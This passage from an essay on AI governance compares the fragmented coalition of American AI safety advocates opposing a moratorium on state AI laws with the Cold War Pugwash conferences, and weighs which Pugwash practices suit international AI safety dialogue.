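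Opponents also have the advantage that existing law stays in force if nobody agrees on a replacement. A bill has to get through committees, both houses and the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. But they have to stop the proposal every time it returns. Supporters of overriding state laws came back with an executive order in December 2025 and the Great American AI Act in June 2026.

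Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, tried to get American safety advocates to cooperate on more than opposition. He reported in 2025 that his efforts had been "somewhat helpful". However, he said that telling groups about each other's work would not lead them to pick a single task and change their plans to support it, because they had different funders and interests.

Green-Lowe's experience fits what happened with the moratorium. Groups that learned of the threat could oppose it with the staff and arguments they already had, but writing a bill together would have required some of them to drop their own projects and explain the change to their donors. A funder who wanted a joint bill could offer to pay for the work, but his account gives little reason to expect such a bill to emerge from meetings alone.

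### What Pugwash achieved

Scientists worried about nuclear weapons faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences have continued since then and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

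Russell believed that only a world government could prevent such a war, but Pugwash, which grew out of his manifesto, was loosely organised. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes how national Pugwash groups hosted most of the meetings and differed in how they worked and raised money. Alongside them were protest movements such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100, which Russell founded and which practised civil disobedience. The scientists could therefore talk quietly to officials while others pressed governments in public.

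Participants in the Pugwash conferences attended as individuals, so they could discuss ideas that their governments had not approved. At a 1962 conference, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in his negotiations with President Kennedy. The two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations, so the treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The scientists had helped to give the two leaders a technical option, but could not make either of them accept it. The governments were also negotiating through their own channels, so nobody can say how much difference the conferences made.

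AI researchers could copy the private meetings and the attention to technical detail. Senior Chinese and Western scientists already meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, and issue joint statements. They can work out how one country could check another's use of AI chips without sharing a view of politics. Loosely connected national groups also suit the field because most of its organisations want to stay independent.

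Other conditions are less favourable for AI researchers than they were for the Pugwash scientists. Instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from another country, but a company can train a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre, and inspectors would need access to chips or records that the owner wants to keep secret. The first treaty came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and many AI researchers doubt that they have that long. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that the Pugwash scientists wanted to control, whereas private companies own the most advanced AI models. Many of the researchers best placed to advise on limits hold shares that could lose value if governments adopted them.
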